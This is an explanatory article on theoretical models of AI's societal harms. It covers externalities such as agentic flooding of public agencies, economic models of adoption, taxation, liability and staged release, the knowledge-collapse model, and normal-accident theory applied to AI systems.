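# How deployed AI systems cause harm to society: theoretical models of accidents, political destabilisation and other externalities

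## What a societal externality of AI is

A societal externality of artificial intelligence (AI) is a harm that the use of an AI system causes to people who did not build it, buy it or agree to its use. The term "externality" comes from economics, where it means a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who take no part in the decision, and that the activity's price does not reflect.

The textbook case is factory smoke. A steelmaker pays for coal, machines and wages, but nobody sends the owner a bill for the soot on the washing downwind or for the neighbours' bad lungs. Suppose one more tonne of steel earns the owner a profit of 10 and does 15 worth of damage to the neighbours. The owner makes the tonne, and the town as a whole is 5 worse off. No one here is malicious or careless, and the factory works just as its engineers meant it to. (The classic remedy, which goes back to the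 economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax equal to the damage.)

Public agencies now face something similar in the form of text. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that puts real strain on a government service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents. The requests include benefit claims, court filings, objections to tax valuations and comments on planned rules. The paper's explanation is that people tend to file when the benefit they expect exceeds the effort and expense of filing.

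Suppose an appeal has a one-in-ten chance of winning 200 euros, so it is worth 20 euros on average. If writing it takes an evening that the claimant values at 30 euros, the claimant doesn't bother. If a chatbot cuts the writing to a few minutes, the claimant files the appeal, and a clerk spends 80 euros' worth of working time answering it. Taxpayers pay the 80 euros, not the claimant or the chatbot's maker, and everyone further back in the queue waits longer. Often the agency never charged for the clerk's time, because the effort of writing an appeal kept the number of appeals down. FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* reports a similar change in responses to government requests to industry. Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the US Department of Transportation, said at a conference that a request used to bring in perhaps 10 responses and now brings in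 500.

Calling the flood of extra appeals an externality means only that the people who decide to file do not weigh the full burden their appeals create. It does not settle whether anyone should stop the flood, because some of those appeals come from people who were entitled to the money but had found the forms too hard.

### Customers, users and everyone else

Harm to paying customers differs from an externality because a company can lose sales over it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates the difference with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault. A brake failure can injure both the people in the car and pedestrians. Buyers who know about the fault will pay less for the car or go elsewhere, which gives the company a reason to fix it. Pedestrians can't apply the same pressure because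 they aren't buying the car, so the company has much less reason to take their injuries into account unless liability law or regulation provides one.

An internality is a harm that users impose on themselves through bias, misinformation or lack of self-control. For example, a claimant suffers an internality if she relies on a legal precedent that a chatbot invented and loses a case she could have won. If her filing also takes up a judge's time, it creates an externality as well. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, include serious repercussions for users among a system's externalities, such as addiction to social networks that companies tune for engagement. Under the definition used here, the harm from that addiction is an internality to the extent that it results from the user's own lack of self-control.

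The same paper contains a formal definition for software that optimises something. Let θ stand for the system's settings, U(θ) for the provider's gain, B(θ) for the true benefit to society, and B̂(θ) for that benefit as the provider has understood it. The provider considers every setting at which neither U nor B̂ can rise without the other falling, and among these picks the one with the highest B̂. Call it θ\*. Someone who knew the true B would go through the same steps with B in place of B̂ and arrive at θ°. The externality is

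ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°),

and it is a harm when ΔB is negative. The route-finding app Waze is a good illustration: heavy use of such apps can worsen congestion for all drivers, including those who don't use them, and a provider that counts only its own users' minutes will miss this.

The definition is narrow because it assumes a provider who wants to do right and only lacks information. If B̂ equals B, then ΔB is zero. But the steelmaker knows about the smoke, and the smoke is still an externality. Kulynych and colleagues grant that a fully informed provider can also cause externalities when the system's goal is harmful, yet their formula would give zero in that case.

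### Why nobody gets the bill

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, gave an early explanation of why companies will spend too little on preventing such harms. The people whom AI hurts are often not the people who buy it. For example, a court may buy a biased tool for deciding who waits for trial in jail, but the tool harms the accused. It may be difficult to hold any one company strictly liable for other harms, such as people coming to trust online sources less. Some losses could exceed what a company or its insurer can pay, and future generations can't sue. The argument is based on incentives, not measurements. It also assumes that companies care only about profit, which the three authors call a kind of worst case and do not find plausible.

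The trust example is a diffuse harm, one spread over so many people or institutions that no single victim, act or culprit accounts for much of it. If ten thousand applicants each wait a week longer for a decision, none has a loss worth taking to a lawyer. Delay makes matters worse, since the damage may become visible only after it has built up for years. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, compare large-scale AI harms to climate change for this reason. The causes are also mixed. A court's backlog may come partly from chatbots, partly from a change in the law and partly from unfilled posts, and the chatbots' share is itself divided among model makers, claims companies and claimants.

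The hardest part of charging someone for a harm is establishing how things would have gone without them. Schmitz and colleagues started from 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and kept 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, where officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI for a change in demand. Officials did so in 58 of them. Some German social courts, for instance, attributed a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. It would be odd if so many independent reports were all mistaken, but only 25 of the 84 cases include figures over time, and some of the volumes that the team plotted began rising before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. AI's contribution is therefore harder to measure than a chimney's emissions, and the team makes no claim about how much of any surge AI caused.

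### Accident, misuse and structure

People who study AI risk long divided it into accidents and misuse. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse is harm from people who use a system unethically, most clearly when they mean to do damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to one engineer or one culprit. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes many people's incentives and surroundings.

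Their historical example is the railway before the First World War. One prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, is that interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Structural risk in this sense is risk that arises even though no one has failed or meant harm. A useful test is to ask whether the danger would go away if one agent behaved better. If it would barely shrink, then, as with the steep slope behind an avalanche in their comparison, it makes more sense to ask what created the dangerous conditions than what triggered the harm.

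An AI system's surroundings also influence the system. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared jerky stops would make the car look worse than its competitors.

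Public agencies flooded with comments provide examples of both misuse and structural harm. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator rejected rules to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. A company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform had generated those comments, according to a Los Angeles Times report reprinted by Government Technology. The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and most of those who replied said they had sent nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026). This was misuse, and stopping the people behind the campaign would have stopped the flood. It is harder to say whether the comments changed the outcome. The vote was 7 to 5, according to Planning Magazine, so a little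 extra pressure could have decided it, but the gas industry was lobbying hard anyway.

In most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, by contrast, ordinary people write in good faith with the help of a chatbot that works as it should. Removing any one of these people, or even any one chatbot company, would hardly shorten the queue, because several providers offer the same ability for free.

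The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is a way of looking at any risk rather than a third category of risk. The Uber crash can be partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". One reader objected that even "accident" was too kind a word, because the engineers must have known that they were making the car less safe. Another comment pointed to the finer scale that lawyers use, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. That scale works well for grading the blame of individuals but is less useful when nobody is to blame.

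### Two meanings of systemic risk

"Systemic risk" differs from structural risk. In finance, it usually means the danger that connected failures bring down the financial system. Uuk and colleagues use it for large-scale risks to societies or economies, whether or not failures spread between institutions. They screened 1,781 documents, kept 86, and identified 13 categories of risk, including democracy, the economy, loss of control and irreversible change, as well as 50 sources that contribute to these risks. Their review shows which risks academics worry about, but it explicitly does not judge how plausible those risks are.

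They take their definition of systemic risk from the European Union's AI Act, which describes it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are models that can serve many purposes. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, basic rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act's recitals mention a chain reaction that could hit an entire city, which is closer to the financial sense of the term.

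The law applies the term "systemic risk" to models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). This is a workable way to decide who has extra duties, but a poor way to predict where harm will occur. A flood of appeals requires only competent prose that is cheap to produce, so it is arguably not "specific" to the most capable models.

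### From capability to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a simpler tool, a causal chain with five links: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. The public-agency case fits this chain as follows.

Development happens when a company trains a model that can write fluent legal prose, and diffusion happens when chatbots make that ability available to everyone. No one has been harmed at this point. Use begins when a claimant pastes a rejection letter into a chatbot and asks for an appeal. In 87% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues gathered, people used AI to generate text in this way and still handled the rest of the process by hand.

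The initial harm is that an office receives more than its staff can read. The length of requests matters as much as their number. Requests are more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, with half showing both. Some submissions to German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* cites a caseworker for a British member of parliament, who told the Guardian that half the emails her office receives are "some form of AI".

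Impact is what follows from the overload, such as backlogs and missed deadlines. Part of it comes from the agencies' own defences. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from some internet addresses. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments had already made filing harder. Fees and in-person appointments deter poor and less digitally skilled people most, so the harm may fall on people who have never used a chatbot. Schmitz and colleagues judge the effects observed so far to be moderate. The link between worse service and lower trust in government rests on older research into public administration, not on their cases.

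Bernardi and colleagues admit that a real case has a huge number of steps, which can be mapped onto the five links in several equally valid ways. For example, one could equally call the new fee the initial harm. They built the chain to find places to intervene, above all in the later links, where society can adapt to a capability that is already available. The chain runs in only one direction, so it fits structural cases poorly, because their effects can feed back into their causes. An agency's new rules, for instance, may send still more people to their chatbots.

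### What a model of harm is for

A model of such harms can serve three separate purposes: explaining a harm, deciding what ought to be done about it, and predicting it. The idea that people file more when filing gets easier explains the floods of filings rather well. But a minister can't use it to decide whether to charge a fee, because that depends on how much a shorter queue is worth relative to poor applicants' access, and no causal explanation can settle that trade-off. Nor can anyone use it to predict which office will be overwhelmed next year. Schmitz and colleagues drew up a matrix of 13 factors for that purpose, such as how lucrative a successful claim is and how much slack the budget has, but they have yet to test whether it predicts anything. Many disagreements about AI risk come from judging a model meant for one of these purposes by the standard of another.

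The models come from six broad views. Economists look for harm that AI products do to others and that developers don't pay for. On the safety-engineering view, accidents arise from whole systems, including people and procedures, and seldom from one faulty part. On the structural view, competition and interdependence can push sensible actors into risks that none of them would choose alone. Those who take the institutional view ask how AI use could destabilise politics by weakening the courts, agencies, elections and media that politics depends on. On the erosion view, losses too small to alarm anyone add up until something important is gone. Sceptics answer that AI spreads slowly through organisations and that people usually adapt in the meantime.

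## The economic view: harms that developers do not pay for

Economists treat the harm from an AI system much as they treat smoke from a steel mill. A firm weighs its gains from a technology against only the damage that it will bear itself. If others bear enough of the damage, the firm will use the technology too widely, too early or in the wrong industries.

Recent models of AI's harms add learning and irreversibility to the standard economic account of pollution. They include learning because nobody yet knows how large the damage will be, and irreversibility because a society that has built its schools or offices around AI may find it hard to stop using it. Much of the disagreement among economists about whether to slow AI down comes from their different assumptions about learning and irreversibility.

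### When to switch to a risky technology

Much of this work starts from a model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the model, each of the economy's many sectors uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Examples include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and waves of AI-aided cyberattacks. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

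At the start nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. Every quiet year makes it a little less likely, so waiting has a value. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should switch a sector to the new technology once

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη [ Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ) ].

The left side is the yearly gain from using the new technology now, and the right side is the yearly expected loss. The symbols mean the following:

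- Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and the new technology, and gₒ and gₙ are the rates at which they improve each year.
- α is how well the new technology suits the sector, which produces αQₙ with it and Qₒ without it.
- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming.
- η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.
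- δ is the damage per unit of Qₙ, so the damage grows as the technology improves.
- ρ is the discount rate, at which society marks down future output.

The square bracket gives the loss to a stuck sector. It is the present value of everything the old technology would have gone on to produce, minus the value of living with the new technology for ever. When damage exceeds output (δ > α), that second value is negative, so subtracting it increases the loss.

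A private firm makes the same comparison but uses γ, the damage it bears itself, instead of δ. Because γ is smaller than δ, the firm expects a smaller loss and switches sooner.

An invented example, which is not in the paper, illustrates the size of the gap. Let α = 1, Qₒ = 1, Qₙ = 1.5, ρ = 0.05, gₒ = 0.01, gₙ = 0.03, λ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and δ = 2. Switching gains 0.5 a year. A stuck sector loses 25 in old output (1/0.04) and 75 in net damage (1.5/0.02), a total of 100. Multiplying by λη = 0.05 makes the right side 5μ, so the planner switches once the probability of disaster, μ, is below 10%. For a firm that bears 60% of the damage (γ = 1.2), the net damage is only 15. The right side falls to 2μ, and the firm switches once the probability is below 25%.

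With λ = 0.1, the odds of a disaster fall by about a tenth in each quiet year. If the quality gap between the technologies stayed fixed, the planner's extra wait would be about 11 years, the time the odds take to fall from 1:3 (a probability of 25%) to 1:9 (10%). But the new technology's lead would widen in the meantime, making switching more attractive to the planner too. Allowing for this cuts the extra wait to just under eight years, which is still a long time for a firm to expose other people to the risk.

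The model's oddest result is that the planner becomes more cautious when the new technology improves faster. In the example, raising the rate of improvement from 3% to 4% a year lowers the planner's threshold from 10% to about 5.7%. The yearly gain from switching today is still 0.5, but the net damage to a stuck sector doubles from 75 to 150, because the damage grows along with the technology. A faster-growing technology also has most of its value far in the future, so delaying it by a few years loses relatively little of that value.

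The proof that faster growth calls for slower adoption covers only the time after some critical date. Faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the years, which favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) add, in the abstract of the published version, that the damage must be large. The result also depends on damage rising in step with capability. If developers got better at preventing misuse as their systems improved, faster growth could again be a reason to adopt the technology faster.

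To illustrate their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology leads to disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. They also assume a 50% chance that a sector that has adopted the technology cannot stop using it, and damage of one to five times the sector's output. Optimal adoption then takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. These timelines deserve little weight because the inputs are guesses. For example, the 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

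Firms can also adopt AI in the wrong order. They start where their own losses would be smallest, even though other people's losses may be largest there. For example, AI-made disinformation on social media may be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for the platforms.

A tax can correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology if the government sets it separately for each sector, equal to the expected damage to others. In the invented example, this tax comes to 0.3 a year when the probability of disaster is 10%. It leaves the firm a gain of 0.2, equal to its own expected loss, so the firm waits as long as the planner would. But to set such taxes, a government would have to know the public and private damage in every sector. A uniform tax on AI use needs less information, but it can only delay adoption, not change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also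 consider a cruder rule, which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free. They prove that some rule of this kind does better than no regulation, at least when sectors differ only in their damages.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In that model, society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is mostly for simplicity. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces it and reaches very different recommendations.

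His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, society can discover this in the first period only by using it. Using it at half scale gives a one-in-two chance of discovering the harm, and using it at full scale makes discovery certain. Full use brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. Suppose first that society can stop after the first period. Then full adoption at once is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is below

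(1 + β)b / (d + βb),

where β is the weight that society gives to the second period. (The January 2024 version prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own expression for the payoff leads to a plus.)

For example, let b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9. If there were nothing to learn, society should adopt only when harm is less than 25% likely. With learning, the limit rises to about 39%. If harm is 35% likely, the first period brings an average loss of 0.4. But there is a 65% chance that the technology turns out to be safe, in which case the second period's benefit is worth 0.9 today. The information is therefore worth 0.585 on average, which is more than the loss.

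If society can't stop, the answer also depends on whether the planner would have adopted without any prospect of learning. Here, an optimist is a planner who would have adopted, and a pessimist is one who would not have. The table shows how learning affects adoption in the first period.

| How society learns | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
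| In the laboratory or by waiting | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Laboratory tests work well for a drug, whose effects on a patient do not depend much on how many other people take it. Gans points out that they work less well when AI interacts with human behaviour, because a test may find a product's direct effects but miss what happens once everyone has adjusted to it. The flood of appeals to public agencies fits his point. Someone who tests a chatbot by asking for one letter of appeal sees a helpful answer, but a queue forms at the agencies only after thousands of people have asked for one.

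The same flood is a problem for the other half of his case, because the ability to write such letters is already too widespread for any agency to withdraw. Harms of this kind, which show up only in use and are hard to undo, belong in the top right cell. The best policy in that cell depends on how worried the planner was initially, so optimists and pessimists can't use the model to settle their disagreement. The model also assumes that full use reveals any harm within one period, but some harms may take decades to appear.

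### Taxes, liability and staged release

A government can apply Pigou's remedy by charging developers in advance for the damage it expects, or by making them pay afterwards for the damage that occurs, as liability law does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that both generally fall short when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator can't tell by how much.

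In the model, a single developer first decides whether to release a product to everyone or test it on a limited number of users, and later decides whether to sell it widely or withdraw it. Each extra user does an unknown amount of harm to the whole population, and the developer bears at most one person's share of that harm.

In another invented case, a product is worth 10 to each user. The regulator thinks the harm to others from each user is equally likely to be 4 or 20. The average, 12, is more than the product is worth, so the regulator would rather run a test first. The developer is almost sure that the harm is 4. If the law makes the developer pay for all the damage, it expects to pay a little over 4 per user and releases the product to everyone at once. Liability would have led the developer to the right decision if it had shared the regulator's beliefs. Liability is weaker still when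 the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

A tax set in advance is based on the regulator's own estimate, so it avoids part of this problem. It works well for the final decision, because the tax is zero if the product is worth having and takes all the revenue if it isn't. It works less well for choosing the size of the test. An optimistic developer expects the test to end in approval, so it values the test more than the regulator does and wants a bigger one. To correct for this, the regulator would have to tax the most optimistic developers the most. But it can't see what developers believe, and if it asks them, they will pretend to be less optimistic than they are.

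Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. The regulator first compares the expected harm from one more user with the value of the product to that user. If the harm is smaller, the developer may release the product to everyone. If it is larger, the regulator allows a test and caps the number of users. The cap is higher when the results are likely to be useful and lower when each test user is likely to cause a lot of harm. After the test, the regulator repeats the comparison and either approves the product or orders its withdrawal. In the invented case, the regulator would approve the product if a conclusive test showed that the harm is 4 and order its withdrawal if the test showed that it is 20.

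The rule works even if the regulator doesn't know a developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so will fill any quota it sets.

The rule's advantage is only over taxes that rise in proportion to the number of users. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax with a sudden jump, which takes away the revenue of any developer who departs from the chosen test size, would do just as well. They report that a later paper by Gans, from 2025, studies a choice between technological paths with uncertain harms to others and reaches the opposite conclusion about taxes, finding that an unrestricted tax imposed in advance achieves the best possible outcome. They attribute the difference to their own assumption that developers hold differing beliefs and keep them private.

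Experts disagree about the dangers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about them, while his fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton call such fears overblown. But this disagreement doesn't show that the assumption is right and developers are always more hopeful than regulators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an interview quoted in the same paper that he expected serious problems in cybersecurity and biology. He added that the only way to deal with such risks was to release products and learn, which is close to Gans's 2024 argument.

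More seriously, the model evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism is justified, the two-stage rule delays a good product and may block it. The rule also depends on being able to withdraw a product. If a release is irreversible, there is no second stage, and the regulator must decide once whether to allow it. A test on a few thousand people may also miss harm that appears only at scale, such as the queues at public offices.

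Staged release is nevertheless a familiar practice. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, in which firms test new products on a limited number of customers under supervision, and more than 50 financial regulators have followed its example. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic, which announced a restricted release of its AI system Claude Mythos in April 2026. This voluntary restriction is consistent with their model, in which developers choose to run tests when they bear some of the harm themselves. In the model, however, these voluntary tests are too large, and developers withdraw too few products afterwards.

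The same framework covers internalities, which are harms to users that the users themselves overlook. Users who know of a harm will pay less for the product, as they would for a car with faulty brakes. If they overlook it, they pay full price. The developer then neither loses revenue nor suffers the harm, so it has no reason to care. Internalities can therefore create a larger gap between private and public interest than externalities do.

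Even a well-designed tax has to be levied on something measurable. A tax on electricity is feasible because utilities meter it, but someone would have to decide which part of a data centre's consumption counts as AI, and companies might move their computing to places with lower taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses Ohio, where a utility told households to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. The state's utilities commission chose a more direct remedy than a tax and made large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not.

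Faivre and Cen think privacy loss and discrimination are much less suited to a tax. They think AI taxes could also do two things besides changing what developers do, which are to compensate the people harmed and to pay for inspectors. A tax set at the wrong rate could still do both.

### Security breaches that spread to others

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) applies the economic view to a more specific harm, the damage attackers can do by taking over a company's AI agents. Companies often give their agents access to data and the authority to act. More capable agents tend to get more access, so an attacker who takes one over can do more damage. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave their agents more privileges than necessary.

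The company chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on defence. Let θ stand for the AI's capability, m for how well the company has organised itself to use AI, and L for how costly breaches are in its industry. When Lθ is above 1, so that defence is worth paying for, the company's best level of use is

θ + m + 1 − 2√(Lθ).

Better AI makes each use more productive, but it also makes a breach more costly. In industries where breaches are expensive, the second effect can outweigh the first over some range of capability. With Choi's figures for healthcare (L = 2, m = 2), the best level of use falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then starts to rise again.

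So far the company is counting only its own losses. Suppose that customers, business partners and other outsiders lose e for every 1 that the company loses. A regulator who can limit the use of AI, but can't dictate spending on security, would then replace the 2 in front of the square root with 2 + e. With no cyber risk, a financial company with θ = 2, m = 2, L = 1.25 and e = 1 would choose a level of AI use of 4.00. Its own expected losses bring that down to 1.84, which is less than half as much but still about seven times the 0.26 that the regulator would allow.

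If the regulator could also set the company's spending on security, Choi's formulas would give a level of about 0.53, twice as high, because better defence makes more use acceptable.

These numbers illustrate how the model works but are weak evidence about real banks. Choi scales L by industry averages for the cost of a data breach but assumes the values of e, and no dataset records how much authority companies give to AI systems of different capability. The model is still more informative than a general-purpose damage term because it specifies where the damage comes from. This suggests a remedy other than a tax. If companies gave each agent only the access its task requires, damage would no longer rise with capability.

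### Where the damage comes from

Most of these models assume a damage function, a formula that turns the use of AI into a loss, and then work out what firms and governments should do. Acemoglu and Lensman use a single term, δ, for disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks. In the model of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, each additional user adds the same amount of harm. Such formulas can show why a company would deploy AI despite the harm, but not how a chatbot overloads a court or distorts an election. No one has measured the quantities that go into them, and Acemoglu and Lensman concede that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values. The models also mostly leave out competition between AI laboratories or between states.

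A less obvious assumption is that developers capture the full value of their products. The firm in Acemoglu and Lensman's model keeps the full value of everything it produces, and the developer in the two-stage model charges users exactly what the product is worth to them. Real firms rarely capture all of it, because some goes to customers and imitators. Gans points out that, for this reason, economists who study innovation have usually worried that new technology spreads too slowly.

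The assumption matters a great deal. In the first invented example, the firm bears 60% of the damage and switches too early. If it also keeps only 80% of what the new technology produces, it waits until the probability of disaster is below about 7%, whereas the planner would switch at 10%. The firm is now too slow, even though it still ignores 40% of the damage. Firms therefore deploy AI too early only where the damage they ignore outweighs the benefits they fail to capture, which could easily be true of social media and false of medicine.

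*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), instead derives the harm from users' choices. It assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to know how a disease works and what is wrong with this patient. Effort spent on learning tends to produce both kinds of knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system. If she writes up the solution, she also adds a little to what all programmers know, but her reward comes almost entirely from the fix.

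If she has an AI agent that gives good advice on her particular case, she can sensibly put in less effort and get results that are no worse. But she also learns less that she could pass on, so she adds less to the community's stock of general knowledge. Effort is less productive without general knowledge, so the next generation makes less effort too. This feedback loop can occur when every user acts reasonably and the AI works as its makers intended, and it gets worse as the advice gets better.

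In symbols, the stock of general knowledge X changes from one generation to the next according to

Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / [ Σ² + 1/(Xₜ + cEₜ) ].

X measures how precisely people know the general facts, E is everyone's total learning effort, and c is how much general knowledge a unit of effort adds. Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Effort rises with X and falls as the AI's advice becomes more accurate.

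When X is small, the stock of general knowledge loses about Σ²X² per generation and gains cE, so it survives if effort shrinks more slowly than X² as X approaches zero. The reward for learning shrinks roughly with the square root of X, so knowledge collapses completely only if effort is very sensitive to that reward. The paper's condition amounts to an elasticity above 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by more than 4%. A sufficiently accurate AI then drives general knowledge to zero from any starting point. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI still lowers the level at which general knowledge settles, but the stock never disappears.

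An elasticity of 4 is a steep response, and the evidence so far doesn't establish it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, after people turned to chatbots for the same help. This supports the first step of the argument, that people contribute less, but it doesn't show that programmers as a group know less than before.

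In the model, welfare can rise with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point and then fall, so deliberately making the advice less accurate may help. A summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy in two phases: a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, then a permanent cap on its accuracy. A government would probably struggle to justify a legal limit on the quality of medical advice. A gentler option is to get better at collecting and sharing what people learn, which in the model always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

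*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises five objections to the model: it divides knowledge into fixed types, it assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, nobody has measured the elasticity, people have long raised similar alarms about technology and thinking, and the proposed remedy is politically infeasible. The second objection is strong, since AI has already helped scientists to design new proteins. But Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer it in an extension where AI generates some general knowledge by itself. If that knowledge is an imperfect substitute for what people discover, the stock can still get trapped at a low level, though no longer at zero. The objection about the elasticity is harder to answer, because the model predicts either a collapse or only a decline depending on its value.

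## The safety-engineering view: accidents as a property of whole systems

Most of the economic models take the damage as given. Safety engineers and sociologists of disaster study how a system that normally works comes to hurt someone. They learned from reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and most agree that a serious accident rarely results from just one broken part or one careless person.

Safety theorists disagree about whether good design and management can prevent accidents that arise from the system as a whole, or only delay them. If companies can prevent these accidents by taking care, taxes or liability for the damage should make them more careful. If they can't, the main choice left is whether to run the system at all, and in what form.

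### Normal accidents

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested that there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted before anyone worked out what was wrong.

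The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that nobody should have expected the operators to do much better. Each fault was small and ordinary, but nobody had planned for the combination. By "normal" he meant that the design of some systems makes an accident of this kind likely sooner or later, however well people run them, not that such accidents are frequent.

Such systems have two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and operators can't see or understand in time. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a fault at one station mostly affects the next. The second is tight coupling, which Perrow defined as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can stop it.

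Combining the two properties gives a grid. The AI examples are additions to Perrow's own.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Rail transport | Nuclear plants; automated share trading |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities; AI risk scores in sentencing |

Systems in the top right cell are the dangerous ones, because complexity produces surprises and tight coupling leaves no time to deal with them. Managers of these systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise when surprises occur, but they also need drilled responses under central command because the coupling is tight. Perrow thought no organisation could meet both needs at once.

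Automated share trading belongs there because each program reacts within fractions of a second to prices that the others have just changed, and competing firms keep their programs secret from one another. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5 to 6% in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss, too fast for anyone to understand what was happening.

A tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending is also opaque, but Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, points out that human institutions act on its scores slowly. A judge can ask questions, and a court can check a year of scores for statistical bias before relying on them further.

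Loose coupling gives people time to notice an error, but it doesn't ensure that they check for one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they were. The US healthcare system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers missed this even though they had worried about bias. Perrow's grid is good at identifying systems prone to sudden disasters, but slow, steady harm like this can come from systems in any of its cells.

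### Why safeguards can cause accidents

Perrow argues that alarms, backups and automatic shut-offs add parts to a dangerous system, and each new part might affect the others. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. An eleventh part raises those numbers to 55 and 165, even if it is a safety device. Most of the new combinations will be harmless, but nobody can test them all. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

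Maas applies the argument to AI. Monitoring software and automatic tripwires can fail without anyone noticing, and they can make it harder to find where a problem started. They also encourage people to trust the machine too much. In the 2003 Iraq war, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system had the authority to refuse its requests to fire, but they approved even mistaken ones out of habit. As a result, coalition missiles brought down friendly aircraft.

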